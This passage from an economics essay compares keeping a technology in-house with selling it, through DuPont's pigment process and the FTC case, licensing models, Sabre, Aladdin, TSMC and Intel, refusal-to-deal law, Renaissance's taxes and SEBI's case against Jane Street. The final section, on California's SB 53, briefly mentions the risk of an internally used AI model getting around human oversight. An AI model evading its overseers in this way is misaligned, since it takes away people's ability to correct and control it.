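Two changes around 1970 made DuPont's process much more valuable. Rutile became scarce, and its price rose from 65 Australian dollars in 1965 to 110 in 1972. New environmental rules also forced the owners of sulfate plants to spend heavily on waste cleanup. DuPont could then make a pound of pigment for about 16 cents, compared with about 21 cents for its competitors.

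Five cents a pound, or $100 a ton, came to roughly $22 million on the 218,000 tons that DuPont sold in 1971. DuPont earned a 29 percent return on its investment in the business in 1972 and estimated that its competitors earned between 3 and 12 percent.

### Building plants instead of selling licences

In May 1972 DuPont's pigments department proposed using this advantage to take most of the market's future growth, and the company's executive committee agreed. The department expected American demand to rise from 713,000 tons in 1971 to between 1 million and 1.1 million in 1980. DuPont would enlarge its existing plants and build a new one, later sited at De Lisle, Mississippi, to raise its market share from about 31 percent to 56 percent by 1980 and perhaps 65 percent by 1985.

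Competitors had been asking DuPont for a licence for years, and it had turned them all down. In 1974 NL Industries, formerly National Lead, offered to buy another company's pigment plant if DuPont would supply the technology for using low-grade ore in it. Harold Clark, who managed DuPont's research on the pigment, advised against it because NL had enough customers to take the sales DuPont needed to make its new plants profitable. He also thought that DuPont's advantages in ore and scale were temporary, and that it would gain more from them by increasing its market share than by collecting royalties.

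DuPont could charge a licensee at most the 5 cents a pound that the process saved, but it earned the full difference between price and cost on each pound it made itself. That difference was about 12 cents, based on 1972 costs and the early 1974 pigment price of about 28 cents a pound.

But DuPont also had to pay for the plant. It expected De Lisle to cost about $165 million and produce 130,000 tons a year, or about 63 cents per pound of yearly capacity. A 10 percent return on that money would take more than 6 cents a pound, leaving just under 6 cents. By this rough arithmetic, which mixes figures from different years, making a pound was only slightly more profitable than licensing a competitor to make it for the full 5 cents.

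Licensing would also have let DuPont collect royalties on pigment that its competitors were already selling. Those competitors and foreign producers supplied about 495,000 tons in 1971, and a royalty of 5 cents a pound on all of it would have brought in almost $50 million a year. William Shepherd, an economist who testified for the FTC's staff, argued that DuPont could have licensed the process, lowered costs across the industry and still made extra profits.

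In practice DuPont would have collected much less than $50 million. Many competitors would have had to build new plants before they could use the process, and none would have paid DuPont the entire saving. Cheaper production would also have encouraged them to expand, which would have lowered the price of DuPont's own pigment. In 1975 DuPont's planners predicted that, even without licences, several competitors would build plants if it cancelled De Lisle, and the resulting glut would push the price about 2 cents a pound below what it would otherwise have been.

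DuPont was more willing to share technology that gave it no special advantage. The plant it built for the paint company Sherwin-Williams used rutile, as other competitors' chloride plants did. DuPont also discussed licences with Japan, Brazil, the Soviet Union and China, where a licensee would have done less harm to its American sales. None of those talks had led to a deal by 1979.

### The complaint against DuPont

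In April 1978 the FTC accused DuPont of trying to monopolize the American market. Its staff objected to the way DuPont combined three practices. DuPont was building enough capacity to take nearly all the growth in demand, setting prices high enough to pay for its own plants but too low for competitors to afford theirs, and refusing to license the process, which competitors could master only by building large plants and learning from them.

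Much of the evidence came from DuPont's own documents. When the chemical company Kerr-McGee raised its price in June 1972, DuPont's sales director advised against following, partly because an increase "would markedly improve our competitors' economics" and let them expand. DuPont's planners had compared building De Lisle with keeping the company's existing market share. The FTC's staff calculated from the planners' projections that building would bring in $387 million more by 1992, because DuPont could charge more once it dominated the market. Clark replied that the planners had made a real forecast only up to 1985, and that a computer had mechanically extrapolated the prices for later years.

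The staff did not claim that any one of these actions was illegal by itself. They wanted DuPont to sell De Lisle and another plant, and to license its technology to competitors for free. Washington Monthly ridiculed the case because the agency was in effect attacking a company for low prices, and pointed out that competitors as large as Gulf and Western could have developed the process themselves.

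Miles Brown, the judge who first heard the case, dismissed it in 1979. He held that DuPont was free to prefer long-run profits to immediate royalties, and that it did not have to give up its lead just because its competitors were five to ten years behind.

The FTC's commissioners upheld the dismissal in October 1980. They found DuPont's conduct reasonable because it was "consistent with its own technological capacity and market opportunities". DuPont had planned no more capacity than its demand forecasts justified, and De Lisle was no larger than an efficient plant needed to be. Nobody had shown that DuPont sold below cost. DuPont also had good reasons to announce its plans early, since customers were worried about shortages and it needed permits for the site.

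The Commission thought that discouraging competitors' expansion was plainly part of DuPont's plan, although Brown had concluded that DuPont did not use prices strategically. It also thought DuPont was on the verge of monopoly power. It still allowed DuPont to use a cost advantage the company had developed itself, even though this might leave little room for anyone else.

### What the plan achieved

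DuPont's share rose from about 30 percent in 1972 to 42 percent in 1977, and no competitor started building a new plant in the United States during the 1970s. The US International Trade Commission compared monthly prices from 1976 to 1979 and found that no price change lasted unless DuPont had started it or soon followed (*Titanium Dioxide from Belgium, France, the United Kingdom*, 1979).

Still, DuPont fell well short of its plan, which had called for a market share of almost 52 percent in 1978. Americans used about as much of the pigment in 1977 as in 1972, so DuPont could gain sales only by taking them from competitors. Most of the sulfate plants it had expected to close stayed open. The De Lisle plant, planned for 1977, was not due to open until 1979, and DuPont had already spent $142 million on it.

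Because DuPont kept its process in-house, it could profit from it only by selling more pigment, and each new plant was a bet on future demand. Licensing would have shifted part of that risk to licensees, who would have had to pay for their own plants.

### Why DuPont's lead lasted longer than Kiva's

Amazon and DuPont each had the complementary assets it needed, including a large business that could use its technology, and each could expand that business without anyone else's help.

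Amazon's and DuPont's technologies differed greatly in how hard they were to copy. Anyone who visited a warehouse with Kiva robots could see the main idea, and Kiva's customers had used the system for years. Designing a good robot and the software to direct it still took skill, but engineers and managers could take much of that skill to a new company, and a few million dollars was enough to start one.

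The basic chemistry of DuPont's process was no secret either, and DuPont believed that the scientific literature had already disclosed it. Competitors lacked the practical knowledge of how to run the process in a large plant, and somebody who left DuPont with that knowledge would still have needed a plant costing well over $100 million to use it. DuPont estimated in 1975 that competitors would need about ten years to solve the problems of low-grade ore and scale, and less time if they had reason to expand. By then DuPont had been the only company with the process for more than 20 years, although for most of that time its competitors had cheap rutile and little reason to want the process.

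Companies that could not get the technology from Amazon or DuPont also had different alternatives. Shopify was able to buy a warehouse robot maker seven years after Amazon bought Kiva. NL was still only planning a new chloride plant three years after DuPont turned it down. It expected to build the plant in the early 1980s, once the technology for it had come out of development in Germany.

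## When selling beats keeping

DuPont could protect its pigment business by refusing NL a licence because no other company was yet selling a process for cheap ore. Refusing protects an owner much less when a competitor has equally good technology, because the buyer can get it from that competitor instead. The owner then faces a new producer anyway and has earned no fee.

### Two owners of similar technologies

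Arora and Fosfuri built their theory of licensing around this situation. The Cournot market used earlier, with a price of 1 − Q and no production costs, shows how it works. Two owners who keep their technologies to themselves earn 0.111 each. If one of them licenses a newcomer, three firms compete and each earns 0.0625. The seller collects the newcomer's profit as its fee, for a total of 0.125. The three firms together earn less than the two did, but the other owner bears the loss.

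| What one owner earns | If the other holds back | If the other sells one licence |
|---|---|---|
| By holding back | 0.111 | 0.063 |
| By selling one licence | 0.125 | 0.080 |

Selling pays better in both columns, so both owners sell. Each earns 0.08, which is 28 percent less than if neither had sold. Their customers benefit because the price falls from 0.33 to 0.20.

The owners also have no reason to stop at one licence each. If one of them sells a second, five firms earn 0.028 each and that owner receives three of those profits, or 0.083. In general, if k firms use one owner's technology, counting the owner, and m firms use the other's, the first owner receives k/(k + m + 1)². This is highest at k = m + 1, so each owner always wants one more user than the other has. When each technology has ten users, each owner earns only 0.023.

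In practice, licensing deals cost money because somebody has to write the contract and teach the licensee to use the technology, and this cost limits the race.

| Cost of each deal | What the two owners do | What each earns |
|---|---|---|
| 0.020 | Neither sells | 0.111 |
| 0.015 | Both sell one licence, or neither does | 0.065 or 0.111 |
| 0.010 | Both sell one licence | 0.070 |

When a deal costs 0.015, each owner sells only if it expects the other to sell. The owners earn more when a deal costs 0.02 than when it costs 0.01, because the higher cost stops them from selling. Arora and Fosfuri concluded from the general version of this result that stronger patents can reduce their owners' profits by making licences easier to write and enforce.

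A seller that collects only part of the buyer's profit has less reason to start licensing. If two firms own the technology, the first licence is profitable only if the seller gets at least 78 percent of the buyer's profit. The threshold falls to 56 percent with three owners and 36 percent with five, because the other owners bear more of the damage from the buyer's competition.

The argument also weakens if the two technologies make noticeably different products, because a licensee then competes mainly with its own licensor. In the extreme case, each owner has a market to itself and earns 0.25, and the rule for a sole owner applies again.

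### What chemical companies did

The market for ethylene glycol, the main ingredient of antifreeze, shows how one firm that licenses its technology can lead competitors to license theirs. *The Licensing Dilemma* (Fosfuri, 2006) reports that Union Carbide, the world's largest producer, kept its process for its own plants. Scientific Design, an engineering firm, had a competing process but made no ethylene glycol, so it had no sales to protect. It licensed aggressively, and its process came to account for the largest share of world capacity. Shell both used and licensed its own process, and Union Carbide eventually began to license too, though very selectively.

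By contrast, companies became more cautious about licensing the technology for making acrylic acid, an ingredient of paints and adhesives. The Japanese company Nippon Shokubai used to license its process, but later every company with the technology also produced the acid and had about as much to lose from licensing as the others. They now mostly license in fast-growing markets that they could not otherwise reach. Fosfuri calls this a sort of tacit collusion. So although an owner cannot gain by restricting licensing alone, a few similar owners who deal with each other for years may manage to restrict it together, as chemical cartels did openly before the Second World War.

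To test the theory more widely, Fosfuri used a database of chemical plants. Fosfuri first used the plants from 1980 to 1985 to identify which of 153 large companies had the technology for each of 107 products. Fosfuri then counted the plants that each company licensed to others from 1986 to 1996 in each of seven regions, which gave 1,748 combinations of company, product and region.

Companies licensed more when other companies had a process for the same product. Having five such rivals instead of none raised licensing by about 50 percent, other things equal. Licensing peaked at about six rivals and then declined, presumably because competition among so many sellers drove down fees. Companies with a larger share of the product market licensed less. According to Fosfuri, a rise in market share from 5 to 10 percent cut licensing by about 40 percent. A typical increase in the differences between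 products made by different processes had about the same effect.

The directions of these effects are more reliable than their sizes. The published coefficients actually imply a cut of about 28 percent for market share and 56 percent for product differences. Fosfuri also warned that companies may have licensed to make their process the industry standard, which would produce a similar pattern. This concern matters less for mature chemicals.

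A more serious limitation is that the test counts licensed plants without distinguishing a company's newest process from an older one. Fosfuri notes that companies usually prefer to license older technology. The theory also assumes rival processes are about equally good. An owner with a clearly cheaper process may still refuse to license it to anyone, as DuPont did, while its competitors license inferior processes.

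BP's licensing of two products differed in line with the theory. It had good technology for making both acetic acid and polyethylene, a common plastic. In acetic acid, it had a large market share and usually licensed only to enter markets that were otherwise closed to it. In polyethylene, its share was small and many other companies sold processes for making the plastic, so it licensed to almost anyone.

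Even an owner with no product of its own may earn more by refusing some buyers. *The Effects of Downstream Competition on Upstream Innovation and Licensing* (de Bettignies, Gainullin and colleagues, 2018) models an inventor who can license a cost-saving technology to one or both of two competing firms. The inventor sells to both if customers rarely switch between the firms, but earns more from an exclusive licence if they switch easily, because a sole licensee can take the other firm's customers and will pay for that advantage. American data on licensing deals from 1976 to 2006 fit this pattern.

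### Sabre: a booking system for every airline

American Airlines built Sabre with IBM in the early 1960s to track its own seats, which clerks had until then recorded mostly on cards. For more than a decade American used Sabre only in-house. In 1976, after plans for a shared industry system collapsed, United Airlines announced that it would put terminals for its own system, Apollo, in travel agencies. American quickly did the same with Sabre.

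Travel agents would have had little use for a terminal that listed only American's flights, because most of their customers flew with other airlines. Sabre therefore listed those airlines' flights too, and American later began charging them for each booking. American also put its own flights first on the screen, where agents were most likely to choose them, until federal rules banned this in 1984.

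American thus had two sources of profit from each terminal. Suppose an agency makes 100 bookings a day, 20 of them on American, and the other airlines pay $3 a booking. American collects $240 a day in fees. If listing its own flights first wins it ten bookings a day from other airlines, at a profit of $40 each, it gains another $400 and loses $30 in fees. Most of the value then comes from owning both the airline and the system. If American's flights were not listed first, it would still collect the $240, but any other owner of Sabre could collect the same amount.

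American's parent company sold a minority of Sabre's shares to the public in 1996 and handed the rest to its own shareholders in 2000. By then other airlines had complained for years about paying a competitor to list their flights, and an independent Sabre was easier for them to accept.

Selling other airlines a place on Sabre's screen did little damage to American's flying business because it didn't give them American's planes, routes or customers. They could also have reached travel agents through Apollo, United's system. If American had kept Sabre to itself, agents would have used Apollo and United would have collected the fees.

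### Aladdin: a risk system that competitors can use

BlackRock's Aladdin began as a tool for measuring the risk of BlackRock's own investments, on a single workstation in a one-room office. Other asset managers now run their portfolios on it. BlackRock's *2025 Annual Report* puts the company's technology revenue for the year at $2 billion, up 24 percent. About $213 million of that came from Preqin, a data company BlackRock had just acquired, according to *BLK Q4 2025 Earnings Call*. Without Preqin, technology revenue grew by roughly 11 percent. Technology revenue grew 13 percent in the year to the second quarter of 2026, and the company attributed much of that growth to Aladdin (BlackRock, 2026).

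A competing manager who uses Aladdin might ask how much a billion dollars of bonds would lose if interest rates rose by one percentage point. If the answer is $70 million, the manager may decide to hold fewer of them. BlackRock can ask the same question about its own bonds and get an equally good answer. One firm's knowledge of its own risk does not make such knowledge less useful to another, except in the rare event that many firms sell the same thing at once, whereas a trading edge loses value when a second firm has it.

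BlackRock also earns its money differently from a trading firm. According to its *Form 10-K* for 2025, its revenue comes mainly from fees charged as a percentage of clients' assets, and it does no trading for its own account that could conflict with clients' interests. At the end of the year it managed $14.0 trillion, of which only $3.4 trillion was in active strategies, which try to beat the market. Most of the rest was in funds that track an index. A fund that tracks the S&P 500 only has to match the index, however good other managers' software may be.

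The remaining danger is that Aladdin helps competitors win BlackRock's clients. Outside technology, BlackRock took in about $22 billion in 2025, or about 16 cents for every $100 it managed. Clients would have to withdraw around $1.3 trillion, 9 percent of the total, before the lost fees equalled BlackRock's technology revenue. A smaller withdrawal would be enough if the money came from active funds, which charge more and probably bring in over 40 percent of its basic fees. But many of those clients would have left anyway, and competitors who could not get Aladdin would buy another risk system.

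Aladdin also becomes more attractive as asset managers move to fewer suppliers and choose systems that do more, a trend reported in Funds Society's *BlackRock's Aladdin revenues increase by 13%*. Switching is expensive once a firm's staff have learned a system and its records are in it, so the income is unusually steady. BlackRock wants more of this income, and by the end of the decade it aims for over $35 billion in annual revenue, with more than 30 percent from technology and private markets, according to KSL's *BlackRock draws $205 billion in client funds as quarterly profit beats estimates*.

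### Intel and TSMC: learning from other people's chips

Intel is a clear example of a company that lost its lead while keeping its technology to itself. For decades it used its factories almost entirely to make chips it had designed. Until the mid-2010s it could usually make smaller transistors than anyone else, which helped it sell faster processors at high prices. TSMC, which Morris Chang founded in Taiwan in 1987, instead manufactured chips for any paying customer and designed none of its own.

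TSMC's customers send it designs and get back finished chips, but they never learn how to run the factory. This indirect sale let TSMC keep its process secret while other companies helped pay for it.

A chip factory costs almost as much to own when it is half empty as when it is full. If a factory costs $20 billion, lasts five years and can process 1.2 million wafers (the silicon discs that chips are made on) a year, it costs about $3,300 a wafer when full, before materials and labour. A company whose own products fill only half of it pays about $6,700. Intel's own products kept its factories well filled for years, so this difference mattered little until its customers' needs changed.

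Higher volume also helps a company improve its process, because engineers can learn something from every wafer about what causes faulty chips. Suppose the cost per chip falls by 20 percent each time a company doubles the total number it has ever made. A company that has made four times as many chips as its competitor has doubled its total two more times, so its cost per chip would be 36 percent lower. Having different customers also helps, because their designs strain the process in different places and expose faults that one company's chips might not.

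Smartphones gave TSMC the volume and the variety. Intel had turned down the chance to make the chip for Apple's first iPhone, a decision its then chief executive, Paul Otellini, later regretted. By the mid-2010s manufacturers were selling more than a billion smartphones a year, compared with roughly 300 million personal computers, and most smartphone chips were designed by companies without factories. Apple moved its iPhone chips to TSMC in 2014. It needed huge numbers of them every year and would pay for the newest process, so TSMC could practise each new process on a large order. Intel had planned its next major process for about 2016 but did not reach large volumes until 2019. TSMC had started selling a comparable process in 2018, and Intel later hired TSMC to make some of its processors.

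Volume is only part of the explanation. Some of Intel's delay came from bad engineering judgement, because it tried to shrink its transistors unusually far in one step without the newest printing machines. Manufacturing for outside customers also doesn't guarantee a lead. GlobalFoundries did so too, but in 2018 it gave up developing the most advanced processes because they cost too much. Samsung makes chips for itself and for others and has usually trailed TSMC.

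Intel tried making chips for outside customers on a small scale in the 2010s and made this a central part of its plans in 2021. The results are still mixed. Xinhua's *Intel Q3 revenue rises 21 pct, net income falls 18 pct* (2026) reports that Intel Foundry, the company's manufacturing business, had revenue of $6.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 58 percent from a year earlier. But this includes what Intel's own product divisions pay for their chips. The business lost $1.9 billion in the quarter, about 28 cents per dollar of revenue. Hsiao (2026), in *Intel slashes 18A costs by 40% as foundry posts US$1.9 billion loss*, reports that Intel has made its 18A process much cheaper to run, but that its work for outside customers remains unfinished.

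Intel now has well-known customers. Microsoft has signed up for 18A and Tesla for its successor, 14A, as Hart (2026) reports in *Intel's $2.1B Foundry Loss Fuels Open AI Chip Play*. (The larger loss in that title appears to be from the previous quarter.) Yet Intel still has to divide its factories between customers and its own products, a problem TSMC never had. In October, Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said that making more of the company's own Xeon server processors was an immediate priority. A company that competes with Intel might reasonably worry about whose chips Intel would make first in a shortage.

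### Where the conditions for selling hold

The firms that did well by selling had several advantages that were weak or missing in the best cases of in-house use.

| Condition | Where it favored selling | Where it was weak or missing |
|---|---|---|
| Another owner sells something similar | Ethylene glycol, Sabre | DuPont's pigment process |
| Each new generation has a high fixed cost | TSMC | Jane Street's Indian options strategy |
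| Customers help improve the technology | TSMC | Medallion |
| Buyers do little harm in the owner's market | Aladdin | Kiva's robots |
| A common standard is worth more than a private one | Sabre, Aladdin | Medallion |

When a company decides whether to sell its technology to outsiders, the fixed cost that matters is the cost of developing the next generation. Money already spent is gone whether or not it sells. Suppose a company's own products bring in $25 billion over the life of each generation. Selling to outsiders would bring in another $10 billion but reduce what its own products bring in by $6 billion, for a total of $29 billion. If a generation costs $20 billion to develop, a company that refuses to sell gives up $4 billion but still makes money. If the next one costs $27 billion, only a company that sells can pay for it.

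A buyer in a distant market may later enter the owner's market. Fosfuri retells the case of RCA, an American company that licensed its color television technology to Japanese manufacturers for use only in Japan. They mastered it and were soon competing with RCA in the United States. An owner therefore has to consider both where a buyer sells today and what it will be able to do in five or ten years. BlackRock runs less of this risk because its customers use Aladdin without getting the means to build it.

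Setting a standard is valuable mainly when a competitor would otherwise set it. Google released Kubernetes partly for this reason, and American Airlines might have waited longer to put its Sabre reservation system in travel agencies if United had not moved first. Becoming the standard helps little when a technology loses value with each additional user, so a trading firm has nothing to gain from making its best forecast popular.

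Often some of the conditions favor selling while others favor keeping. Google now sells its TPUs to competing AI developers, which spreads the cost of designing the chips but helps the makers of rival models. Several of those developers have models of similar quality, so competition among them gives them a reason to sell their models too.

### The secrets nobody hears about

Medallion is famous because it made so much money. Other funds guarded their methods just as carefully but lost money and closed, and few people remember them. Famous cases like Medallion therefore show what in-house use can achieve, but not how often it works.

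Suppose 1,000 firms keep their best technology and 1,000 similar firms sell theirs. Ten keepers and 30 sellers become extremely rich. An accurate history of the ten rich keepers would not show that selling was three times as likely to make a firm extremely rich.

The bias can also run the other way, because the most successful secret may be one no outsider has heard of. Jane Street's Indian strategy and the details of DuPont's plan became public only through legal cases. Secrets that cause no dispute leave much less evidence, whether or not they made money.

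Counting the firms that keep a technology in-house at one moment overstates how many will keep it for good. Sabre in 1970, Aladdin in its first years and Google's TPU in 2016 would all have counted as in-house use, but their owners later sold access to outsiders. Some of the firms that keep their technology to themselves today will probably do the same.

Fosfuri's study avoids much of this bias because it includes large companies that had a technology but did not license it. On average there was about one licensed plant for every three combinations of company, product and region, so most combinations had none. Yet de Bettignies and colleagues cite an estimate that chemical companies obtain 79 percent of the technology they use through licences. Both figures can be right, because a few active sellers can supply many plants and Fosfuri left out the small specialist firms whose income comes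 from licensing.

Large chemical producers commonly refused to license their technology in particular markets, but their refusal rarely kept others out. Chemicals is also one of the few industries where patents work well, which makes technology easier to sell there than in businesses that depend on secrecy.

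## What the law allows, and what outsiders get to see

The chemical producers that refused to license their technology rarely had to defend the decision in court. American law lets a company choose its customers, and a company can usually refuse to deal even with a direct competitor. The Sherman Act of 1890, the country's main antitrust law, limits that freedom only for monopolists and companies close to becoming monopolists, and only in unusual circumstances. The Federal Trade Commission thought DuPont was close to gaining monopoly power, but DuPont still did not have to license its pigment process.

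### The right to refuse

The Supreme Court set out the modern rule in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004). A 1996 law required Verizon, a telephone company, to let competitors use its local network. A customer of one competitor complained that Verizon had filled the competitors' orders badly to keep customers for itself. The Court dismissed the antitrust claim, for reasons quoted at length in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Competition And Monopoly*. Forced sharing may discourage both the owner and its competitors from investing. Judges would have to set prices and other terms, which they are badly placed to do. Competitors who have to negotiate with each other may also end up colluding. (The department withdrew its report in 2009, so it is a guide to the cases and not to current policy.)

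One speaker at the hearings behind that report proposed a test that avoids some of the difficulty over prices: a monopolist would have to accept any offer that made up for the profit it lost to the buyer. In the Cournot market used earlier, a sole owner loses more by sharing its technology than an equal competitor can pay, so the test would not force a sale. It would force one only if the buyer could pay more than the owner lost, and most owners would then sell anyway. A court that wanted more sharing would have to set the fee below the owner's loss, and it would have no market price to use in deciding how far below.

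The Court has nevertheless ruled against a few owners.

| Case | What the owner withheld | Had it supplied this before? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Otter Tail* (1973) | Wholesale electricity, from towns that wanted to run their own power systems | Yes, to other customers | Duty to supply |
| *Aspen Skiing* (1985) | Lift tickets for a pass shared with a competing ski area | Yes, for years | Duty to cooperate |
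| *Trinko* (2004) | Proper access to a telephone network | Only because the 1996 law required it | No duty |

The ski company owned three of Aspen's four mountains and would not sell its competitor tickets even at full retail price. Giving up those sales suggested that it wanted to hurt the competitor. The Court later placed this case "at or near the outer boundary" of the law. ProMarket, an online antitrust publication, explains that in *Trinko* the Court also set *Otter Tail* apart, because the power company already sold other customers the service it refused to sell the towns.

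A firm that has never sold its technology is therefore in a safer legal position than one that sells it and then stops. Renaissance never sold its algorithms, so no competitor could complain of being cut off. Amazon did cut off Kiva's customers, although a court would also have asked whether Amazon had monopoly power. Some speakers at the department's hearings worried that a duty to keep dealing would discourage companies from dealing in the first place. An AI developer with a dominant model might hesitate to let competitors use it for the same reason, but today several developers have models of similar quality.

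Lower courts still disagree about the exceptions. *Antitrust for the AI Era* (Kanter, 2026) describes a 2020 case in which an appeals court rejected the cable company Comcast's argument that *Trinko* had ended refusal-to-deal claims. Some judges recognize a duty to share an "essential facility", something competitors cannot do without. The idea goes back to a 1912 case about railroads that controlled the crossing of the Mississippi at St. Louis. Other courts accept only the *Aspen Skiing* exception, according to Network Law Review.

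Neither exception helped AliveCor, which made a heart-monitoring app for the Apple Watch. Apple changed its heart-rate algorithm and stopped sharing data from the old one with other companies' apps. The Ninth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, ruled that Apple had no duty to keep sharing the data. AliveCor had not argued that *Aspen Skiing* applied, and it failed to show that the data were an essential facility.

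### When the government made Bell share

The best-known exception came from a settlement with AT&T, whose Bell System ran most US telephone service and bought its equipment from an AT&T subsidiary, Western Electric. In 1949 the government sued AT&T, accusing Bell of shutting other equipment makers out of the market. Under a 1956 consent decree, a settlement with the force of a court order, AT&T kept Western Electric but had to license all of its nearly 8,000 existing patents without royalties. Many of them, including those on the transistor, had uses well beyond telephones.

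*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) measures how much other companies built on the free patents. New patents cite the older ones they build on, so the study counts other companies' citations to Bell's patents before and after the decree. It compares these with citations to similar patents that Bell did not own, which show roughly what would have happened without the decree.

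In the 2017 version of the study, Watzinger and colleagues found that the decree increased citations to Bell's patents, their measure of later innovation, by 17 percent, mainly from young and small companies. By that measure, Bell's control had been holding back about one in seven of the inventions that others would have built on its work.

All of the increase came outside telecommunications. A company that could use Bell's patents for free still had few customers for a better telephone exchange, because Bell's own telephone companies bought from Western Electric. Without access to customers, one of Teece's complementary assets, the patents were worth little in telecommunications.

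The decree also kept AT&T out of most businesses other than telephones. Small companies in those other businesses gained free use of AT&T's patents and also lost a potential competitor, so some of the 17 percent may be due to the loss of that competitor.

The comparison also cannot settle the Court's worry about investment. Bell had already made the inventions, so letting others use them could not have discouraged that work. Other companies might have invested less afterwards for fear of similar treatment, but if that affected both groups of patents, comparing the groups would not reveal it.

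Bell's inventions were also public. Anyone could read a Bell patent, learn from it and look for a way around it, which nobody can do with an algorithm that Renaissance has never published. Secrecy may therefore harm others more than the study suggests, if they would have learned something useful from what was kept secret. But outsiders could do little with Medallion's forecasts except trade on them, which would mainly move profit from Renaissance to other traders, whereas the transistor had thousands of uses that Bell was never going to pursue.

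### Taxes on trades that nobody outside saw

Customers often notice what a technology's owner would prefer to hide. Airlines that paid for a place in Sabre could see that American Airlines listed its own flights first. A firm that keeps its technology in-house has no such customers to complain, but it still has lenders, employees, tax inspectors and trading partners, and any of them can bring its business to public attention.

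Renaissance's trouble began with tax. In the United States, investors pay a lower tax rate on profits from assets they hold for more than a year. For much of the 2000s, the top federal rates were 15 percent on these long-term gains and 35 percent on short-term ones. Medallion held most of its positions for far less than a year, so its investors would normally have paid the higher rate.

Renaissance avoided this with basket options, contracts whose value depends on a whole portfolio. Barclays or Deutsche Bank held the shares in its own name, Renaissance's computers traded them, and Medallion owned an option on the result. Medallion waited just over a year to cash in the option, and its investors reported the profit as a long-term gain. They would pay $15 in tax on $100 of profit instead of $35, even if the computers had bought and sold the shares within minutes. The arrangement also let Medallion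 borrow much more than an ordinary brokerage account would have allowed.

A Senate subcommittee published the details in July 2014. It called the options a fiction and estimated that they had saved Renaissance's investors more than $6 billion in tax. Renaissance replied that the options were real, that it used them to borrow and limit losses, and that the tax treatment was lawful. The dispute with the tax authorities ended in September 2021 with a settlement covering 2005 to 2015. Press reports put the total at up to about $7 billion in tax, interest and penalties, and Simons alone agreed to pay an extra $670 million.

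Outside investors would probably not have exposed any of this, because the loss fell on the Treasury and those who were in Medallion before 2005 shared the tax benefit. The investigators got much of their evidence from the two banks that Renaissance needed for the arrangement. They learned how often Medallion traded and how much it borrowed, but they did not need to know how it chose its trades, so the forecasts stayed secret.

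### How Jane Street's lawsuit reached India's regulator

In April 2024, press reports of Jane Street's suit against Millennium revealed that the disputed strategy involved Indian options, and India's market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), began to look at Jane Street's trades. SEBI's order of July 3, 2025, which the National Stock Exchange of India circulated as *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025), gives these reports as the starting point for the inquiry. The exchange already had a record of every trade, but the lawsuit gave SEBI a reason to study Jane Street's.

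SEBI's main example is January 17, 2024, when options on the Bank Nifty, an index of 12 Indian bank shares, were about to expire. Bank shares had opened sharply lower. Between 9:15 and 11:47 in the morning, Jane Street bought 43.7 billion rupees (about $525 million) of bank shares and futures. It accounted for 15 to 25 percent of all trading in most of these shares. Over the same period, it built options positions that would gain if the index fell, equivalent to selling 321 billion rupees of the index. In the afternoon, it sold nearly all the shares and futures it had bought.

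According to SEBI, the morning purchases held the index up, so other traders paid too much for options that gain when it rises and charged too little for options that gain when it falls. The afternoon sales then pushed the index down. This could work because many more people traded the options than the shares. By SEBI's measure, trading in Bank Nifty options that day was 353 times as large as trading in the shares.

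If the purchases raised the index by 1 percent and the sales brought it back down, Jane Street would lose up to 0.44 billion rupees on the shares and futures and gain up to 3.2 billion on the options. It actually made 7.35 billion rupees (about $88 million) on its Bank Nifty options that day.

SEBI alleged that Jane Street engaged in manipulation on 21 days and made unlawful gains of 48.4 billion rupees. Three of those days were in May 2025, after the exchange had warned Jane Street in February about its trading patterns. The other 18 days accounted for about an eighth of the 365 billion rupees that Jane Street made in India between January 2023 and March 2025, a total that Fortune (2025) put at $4.3 billion. SEBI has yet to investigate the rest of those profits.

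Jane Street denies manipulation. It told SEBI in August 2024 that it had traded to manage how much it stood to gain or lose when the index moved, an explanation SEBI called "bland", according to Global Trading. In July 2025 it told its staff the trades were basic arbitrage between two markets. If options imply a price of 101 for an index whose shares cost 100, a firm can sell the index through options, buy the shares and keep the difference. Those trades would produce the combination of positions SEBI found.

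But the two sides of an arbitrage are normally about equal in size, and Jane Street's options position was more than seven times as large as its purchases. Most of the options position was therefore a bet that bank shares would fall. SEBI's case is strongest here, because the firm still has to explain why it bought those shares so aggressively while making that bet.

Other parts of SEBI's case are weaker. SEBI picked most of its days from the 30 on which Jane Street made the most from Bank Nifty options, so large winning positions were bound to turn up. On January 17 the index closed lower than it opened, so a bet against it would have made money without any manipulation, though probably less. SEBI also added up every small price rise in Jane Street's share purchases and got an upward push of 49,048 points. The index itself stood at only about 46,600, so the total shows that the firm bought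 aggressively, but not how far it moved the market.

At a hearing in October 2026, Jane Street's lawyer said that index shares had risen when the firm was selling (Bloomberg, *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court*, 2026). If that happened often, it would be hard to reconcile with SEBI's account. Jane Street also argues that earlier reviews by the exchange and SEBI found no evidence of manipulation (Kochuveedan, *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation*, 2026).

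SEBI barred the firm from Indian markets in the July 2025 order, then lifted the ban after Jane Street deposited the 48.4 billion rupees in escrow. By early October 2026, Jane Street had not resumed trading there. It has appealed to the Securities Appellate Tribunal for more of SEBI's records, but has not challenged the order itself. SEBI's lawyer called the request "absurd" and said that the regulator was still investigating and had brought no formal charges, according to VCCircle's *Jane Street trying to delay probe, seeking ‘absurd’ amount of data* (2026). The tribunal finished hearing arguments on October 21 and put off its ruling, according to Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026).

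The lawsuit has turned out badly for Jane Street, whatever the tribunal decides. It sued over losses it estimated at more than $150 million, and has since stayed out of a market where it had been making nearly $2 billion a year.

### AI models that stay inside the developer

When a developer sells a frontier model, anyone with an account can test it, and thousands of people soon do. Outsiders can't test a model that only the developer's staff can use, so they depend on what the law makes the developer disclose. As of late 2026, the law requires some disclosure, most directly in California.

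California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Each must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk that covers its internal use of its models, including the danger that a model gets around human oversight. Each must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of the risk from internal use, normally every three months. The law protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger.

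The public sees much less than the state does. The summaries are exempt from California's public records law. A developer has to publish a report on a new model's abilities and intended uses when it deploys the model, but SB 53 defines deployment as making the model available to others. A developer could therefore use a new model in-house for a year without telling the public it exists.

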